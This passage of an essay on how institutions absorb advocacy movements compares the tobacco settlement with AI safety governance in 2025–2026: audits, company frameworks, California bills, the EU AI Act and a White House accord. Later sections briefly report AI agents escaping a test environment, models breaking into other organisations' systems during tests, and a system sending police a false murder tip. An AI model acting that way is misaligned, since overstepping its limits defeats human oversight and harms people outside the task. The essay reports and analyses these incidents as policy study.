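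The Senate turned the deal into a tougher bill that charged the companies more and took away most of their legal protection. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertising against it. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on the bill, three fewer than required.

The states then made their own agreements. According to the political scientist Martha Derthick, more than 40 attorneys general had sued by this point. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately, and the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The tobacco companies agreed to pay more than $240 billion in all, about $206 billion of it under the master agreement. They also had to stop advertising cigarettes with billboards and cartoon characters, and fund a new anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative.

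It is still hard to say whether the opponents of the 1997 deal were right. Smokers kept their full right to sue, but the FDA did not get secure authority over tobacco until Congress passed a law in 2009, twelve years after the companies first agreed to that authority. Myers's participation looks like co-optation in the stage model, since he helped negotiate terms that much of the movement rejected. But the movement also wanted the FDA to have this authority, and the opponents had no plan for winning it sooner.

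### What became of the settlement money

The master agreement does not require states to spend any of the payments on preventing smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which Myers represented, reports in *Broken Promises to Our Children* that states will collect $21.7 billion from the settlements and tobacco taxes in the 2026 fiscal year and spend 3.4% of it on helping people quit or keeping them from starting. The yearly totals come from the group's *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*.

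| Fiscal year | State spending on tobacco prevention |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $300 million |
| 2002 | $750 million |
| 2012 | $457 million |
| 2025 | $765 million |
| 2026 | $729 million |

Prices have risen by about 80% since 2002, so the 2026 budget buys little more than half as much as the 2002 budget did. The deep cut before 2012 came when states were short of money after the financial crisis. The CDC recommends that states spend $3.3 billion a year, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and they are spending 22% of that. They could meet the recommendation with less than half of their $7 billion in settlement payments.

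Kentucky received $94.4 million in its latest tobacco settlement payment. The Lexington Times' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* reports that half goes to helping farms diversify and the rest to early childhood and health care funds, with nothing for tobacco prevention. The payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so every state loses some income when its residents stop smoking. Donors who hold shares in AI companies face a similar conflict of interest.

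Only Arizona, California and Massachusetts spent any money on tobacco prevention before 1999. The settlement therefore left most states with more money for prevention than before, though far less than campaigners expected.

Smoking continued to decline while prevention budgets fell. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, about 24% in 1998 and about 10% in 2024. The smoking rate fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement, although the later decline was faster in proportion to the number of remaining smokers. Higher prices and smoke-free workplaces discourage smoking even in states without a prevention campaign, which helps explain the continued decline.

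### The federal cuts of 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Trump administration eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health and dismissed many of the FDA's tobacco staff, including their director. HealthDay's *CDC Cuts Key Smoking Programs Despite Success in Curbing Smoking Rates* (2025) notes that smoking was at an all-time low. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the office had sent most of its $240 million budget to the states, and that the CDC soon told them not to expect that year's money.

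West Virginia, which has the country's highest smoking rates, had relied on the office for nearly three quarters of its anti-tobacco funding. The state's youth programme, Raze, closed, according to Partnership to End Addiction. The government also ended a national advertising campaign in which former smokers described their illnesses. Researchers had estimated that the advertisements produced more than two million extra calls to quit-smoking helplines, NBC DFW reports.

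Professional lobbying recovered part of what the campaigners had lost. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids led a coalition that asked Congress for $310 million for the office. ADA News' *Allocate $310 million toward tobacco control, coalition urges* lists the American Dental Association and 88 other groups as members. Congress provided $246.5 million for 2026 with votes from both parties, and the CDC eventually issued the 2025 state grants. But in an April 2026 letter, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm complained that the office's staff had not returned (ACS CAN, 2026). Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control* reports that the FDA had taken back most of its tobacco staff by then.

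A president could close the CDC office quickly because it was part of his own administration, but he had no such power over state cigarette taxes, local smoking bans or the advertising limits in the settlement. The work campaigners had handed to a federal office was therefore much less secure than the rules they had got legislatures and courts to impose.

### When absorption helped

The 1998 tobacco settlement offers unusually good evidence that enforceable rules matter, because one agreement between states and companies set such rules for the companies' advertising but not for the states' spending. States could sue a company for putting up a cigarette billboard, and the billboards disappeared. The states spent most of their payments on things other than tobacco control, such as roads, and nobody could sue them for it. AIDS activists likewise gained more from the parallel track and accelerated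 approval than from the FDA's early promises of flexibility.

Both campaigns could also measure their results. People could tell whether a new AIDS drug kept patients alive, and surveys counted smokers every year, so an official who adopted the movement's language without getting results would soon look foolish. In community mediation, a court could count the disputes it had settled but had no simple way to measure how much control a neighbourhood had gained, so that aim was easier to drop. The risk of extinction from AI is closer to neighbourhood control, because it is also hard to measure.

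Advocates who are let into an institution need to be able to contradict it. AIDS activists could because they understood the science and had access to patients and clinics of their own. Tobacco campaigners got their best evidence from lawsuits, above all Minnesota's, which forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Neither group had to rely on the institution's goodwill for information, whereas AI evaluators often do.

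Finally, officials and companies had reason to fear what would happen if they refused to negotiate. FDA officials met with ACT UP two weeks after a thousand people had surrounded their building. The tobacco companies negotiated because dozens of states were suing them. The threat can also come from campaigners who disagree with the insiders. Those who rejected the 1997 deal made it harder for the companies to buy legal protection cheaply, though they also helped to delay FDA regulation.

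Two successful campaigns can't show that all four conditions are necessary. Supporters of the carbon cap met the first three, since they could measure emissions, employed their own scientists and wanted a binding limit, but they had little organised support with which to threaten senators who voted no. That makes the outside threat look especially important, though the cap also failed for other reasons.

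## AI safety inside companies and governments

AIDS and tobacco campaigners gained most from enforceable rules. AI safety advocates have wanted such rules since at least March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked for a pause, audits of AI companies' safety work by independent experts, and liability for companies whose systems cause harm. Governments and companies have since responded to all three demands, mostly with versions that leave the companies in control.

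### Independent testing

The letter's signatories wanted outside experts to oversee safety rules that every laboratory would share. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House they would test their systems before release, partly with outside help, but they kept the right to choose the testers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the new American AI Safety Institute examine their major models before release. The institute could not stop a release if a model did badly.

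American officials gained much more power over AI model releases in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

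Campaigners had long wanted a government that could hold back a dangerous model. But without published standards, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

In September President Trump turned to testing that the companies arrange themselves. On the 29th he signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

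The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start a month before they have any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

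Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. But the law sets the accounting standards, a regulator inspects the accountants, and investors can sue over false accounts. AI auditors lack most of these safeguards. Under the accord, they report to the board of the company they are auditing, and the board could keep a damning report to itself.

AI safety researchers themselves are not used to outside checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably even in the worst circumstances. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. One person judged all ten papers, and the sample is so small that the share of alignment papers citing such a check could be as high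 as 28%.

Navaie also points out that no finite set of tests can show a general-purpose system to be safe, because people can use it in unlimited ways. An auditor can usefully establish whether a company followed its own procedures and whether its evidence supports its claims. But a company that advertised a clean audit as proof of safety would be misleading the public, even if the auditor was honest.

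### Limits on dangerous development

The letter's best-known demand was that every laboratory stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Neither happened, and the companies instead wrote safety frameworks, in which they promise to take precautions if a model becomes dangerous enough.

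A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests its models during development, and if a model crosses a threshold, the company must add specified safeguards before continuing. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

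Frameworks partly address Leicht's worry about rigid demands, because their requirements depend on what a model can do. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test and can change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. They may be right, but their argument is also a reason to doubt promises that companies make separately and to want one rule for all of them.

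California's legislature passed such a rule, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and ignored how people used them. Some advocates concluded from the veto that moderation had gained them nothing, since much of the industry had fought a fairly mild bill as hard as it might have fought a strict one.

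SB 53, which Anthropic supported and Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect certain whistleblowers. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The companies' promises are still not purely voluntary, because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

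The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding limit. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Delays to the act have mainly affected its rules for other uses of AI, such as hiring.

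But the act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, while the letter's signatories were worried about training itself. The AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 caused harm before any sale. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents of this kind. Some lawyers think the exemption means the act doesn't cover such incidents. If they are right, Europe can keep a dangerous model off the market under the act but can't stop a company from building it.

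### Legal liability

Liability has made the least progress. Its supporters like it because regulators don't have to predict every danger. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers itself. Liability works poorly for the largest risks, because nobody can sue after human extinction and a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1.5 trillion that risks causing $15 trillion of damage can lose only a tenth of that amount.

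California's SB 1047 originally would have let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm occurred. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, the bill's sponsors limited most penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. After the change, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

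SB 53 creates no general liability for harm. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over damage caused by AI. A separate European directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, so people injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. Americans can already sue under ordinary negligence law, and the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI this way in 2025. But proving that a company's carelessness caused a particular harm is often difficult and expensive.

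President Trump called the September accord "morally binding," but courts can't enforce a moral obligation. In NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said instead that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability," regulation and an end to the race between companies. Companies have probably resisted liability more than testing because they can predict what an audit will cost and cancel it later, but can't predict or cancel a jury's award.

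### The renamed institutes and a narrower agenda

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also focuses on national security and assesses foreign AI systems.

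The new names helped the institutes survive under governments that associated "safety" with censorship or red tape. Researchers who worry about catastrophe lost much less from the change than those who worry about discrimination. Weapons and cyberattacks had always been among AI safety advocates' concerns, and the British institute still studies loss of human control. It reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee.

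Some critics thought the word "safety" was already too narrow. In a London speech in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris included threats to individuals and communities in her definition of AI safety. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, still argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that a government focused on safety would give people audits and reporting requirements without addressing surveillance or the declining power of workers. He compared this with President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence." According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, whom Chen cites, that promise led to more professional policing but left police and prison violence largely unchallenged.

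Chen was right that audits and reporting would dominate. He also feared that the safety agenda would absorb concerns about discrimination. Instead, both governments dropped those concerns from their institutes' work, a harsher outcome than he expected.

Company frameworks are similarly narrow. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that most have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception and requires an ethics committee review for large-scale unlawful discrimination.

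Silva and Oduro also used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten research conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, which they define as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
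| Mention harm to people or social groups, 2020–2025 | 11% | 78% |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the researchers usually counted work on social bias as ethics. They also read only titles and abstracts. Several of the papers they give as examples found that filters for toxic language, which are meant to make AI safer, harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics research, so a safety engineer could easily miss them.

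The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share of the total stayed fairly steady, so the figures don't show that safety research has crowded out ethics research. Few ethics papers focused on two of Chen's main concerns. Of the 4,226 papers, 58 were mainly about labour and 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing. The case that safety displaced these subjects is stronger for governments and companies than for academic research.

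More surprisingly, papers about catastrophic risks were nearly as rare. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Most safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Such research may still help prevent a catastrophe, and some of the most relevant work never appears at conferences. But academic researchers seem to have taken up the parts of AI safety that are easiest to measure on a computer.

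### A broader coalition

Campaigners outside these institutions have moved in the opposite direction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its website features more than 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The Congress of Christian Leaders signed, as did both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

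In a coalition with churches, unions and family groups, AI safety groups gain access to far more people than they have ever organised. The teachers' union has about 1.8 million members, and if one in a thousand attended a protest, the crowd would be larger than any AI safety crowd reported so far. The coalition is also harder to dismiss as a front for a few technology donors, and its conservative members can speak to Republicans who distrust those donors. In return, unions and parents' groups gain technical experts and a larger audience for their own complaints about AI.

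The signatories can agree that humans should stay in charge but mean different things by it. PauseAI means stopping work on the most advanced systems, while an actor may mainly want control over digital copies of her face. SAG-AFTRA won contract terms on such copies after its 2023 strike, so it can get some of what it wants from employers without any limit on superintelligence. Leicht's fear that other causes would take over applies here too.

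The coalition is still narrower than the public that AI affects. None of the organisations on the website works mainly on racial discrimination, so the declaration has brought labour back into the discussion but not race. Signing is also much easier than campaigning together. The coalition's strength will be clearer when some members have to turn down an offer that suits them but leaves out the others.

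### Safety researchers and safety language inside companies

AI companies have absorbed the movement's ideas as well as its people. Campos and Schiff note that terms such as "alignment," which Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes emphasised, are now common in technical research and policy. Some companies now test whether their models deceive people, a problem that few executives took seriously in 2010.

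OpenAI's superalignment team shows what researchers can gain and lose by working inside a company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, for work on controlling systems smarter than humans. The team broke up less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He then moved to Anthropic. OpenAI had received favourable publicity for the promise, but no outsider could make the company keep it.

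That is close to safetywashing, though the people involved may have meant what they said at the time. A useful test is whether a commitment leads a company to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made. NPR reports that the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps in the September accord. For those companies, the accord adds little except a deadline. It could matter more to a signatory that had never let an outsider check its safety controls.

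Governments can also change the meaning of words. On the day of the accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The term now covers even a chatbot that helps people use public services, so a demand to ban superintelligence sounds to a federal official like a demand to ban all AI. Officials adopting a movement's language is a familiar sign of co-optation in the stage model, although Trump seems to have wanted a grander name for the industry more than to confuse its critics.

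### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, two days after OpenAI's president signed the accord, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to several of OpenAI's safety and advisory committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

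ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI didn't explain what information they had shared.

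Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, one of the organisations it had brought in to investigate its escaped agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

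Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might tell an outside investigator more than the rules allow because he thinks the investigator needs to know, and his employer could then truthfully say it fired him for breaking them. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to judge whether its rules were reasonable or whether it applies them equally to people who don't work on safety.

The dismissals could weaken outside audits whichever account is right. The researchers said they feared their former colleagues had become less willing to speak freely. Auditors rely on employees to explain confusing records and point out ones nobody has asked for, and employees are less likely to help if they think they could be fired for it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities or to managers who can act on them, but it does not list outside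 evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what its staff are allowed to tell outside evaluators.

### Restraint the companies have chosen

There is a good case that safety-minded employees have restrained AI companies. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model." OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable systems from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests. These decisions cost the companies money or embarrassed them, and depended on staff who knew how to test models and investigate what went wrong.

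The companies' critics can accept all of this and still find it inadequate. OpenAI itself decided when to stop training and when to resume, eleven days later. That may have been long enough to fix the particular problem, but campaigners had asked for a six-month pause in 2023. Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents the companies have not disclosed. Insiders were not the only people pressing for restraint that autumn, when the companies faced hostile voters, worried officials and Jacob Coxon's public warning.

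By October the companies' separate promises were beginning to resemble a system of self-government. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a structure in which companies regulate themselves and perhaps one another, with the president's approval and little formal supervision. The White House kept some role by creating a task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

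The task force was soon firmer than the accord. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI systems had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, the task force said that reporting such incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies. The companies have reason to take the warning seriously, since the administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June. But Trump had also promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle the growth" of AI, so they can't be sure when he will act.

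On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further than any earlier promise from OpenAI. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their suggested measure was perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the average probability the model gave to each correct next word

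A model that gives the correct word an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10. If the average improves to one in five, perplexity falls to 5. A limit would presumably forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity on an agreed set of texts.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity fails to measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. A model can get much better at hacking or research this way without predicting text any better, so it could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

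Kaplan's objection is serious, but it applies to the measure and doesn't rule out a limit. Two leading companies are now openly discussing a shared limit on what they build, the closest either has come to the 2023 letter. They have not agreed on a number, an inspector or a penalty. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might also break competition law, so they may need a government's help even if they trust each other.

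### Who can enforce each measure

Some of these measures depend on the goodwill of a single company or president, while others would take a vote to remove.

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Who can withdraw or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company, and in California the attorney general | The company, by publishing a new version |
| White House accord | No court | Any company that signed it |
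| US access to models before release | The administration, if it uses export controls | The administration |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding state law |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | The European Parliament and member states |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Nobody yet | The companies |

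The strongest intervention so far was the Commerce Department's removal of Anthropic's models in June, which lasted less than three weeks. California's SB 53 is much milder but would be harder to overturn, as the Senate suggested in 2025 when it voted 99 to 1 to leave state AI laws alone. The EU AI Act is fairly strong and fairly durable, though it is unclear how far it applies to unreleased models.

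The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Doing so would make the voluntary outside audit a legal requirement, and a legislature could add what the accord leaves out, such as a deadline for finishing, a public summary and protection for employees who talk to the auditor. The companies have already agreed to the audits in principle, so it would be awkward for them to argue that they couldn't comply with a law requiring them.
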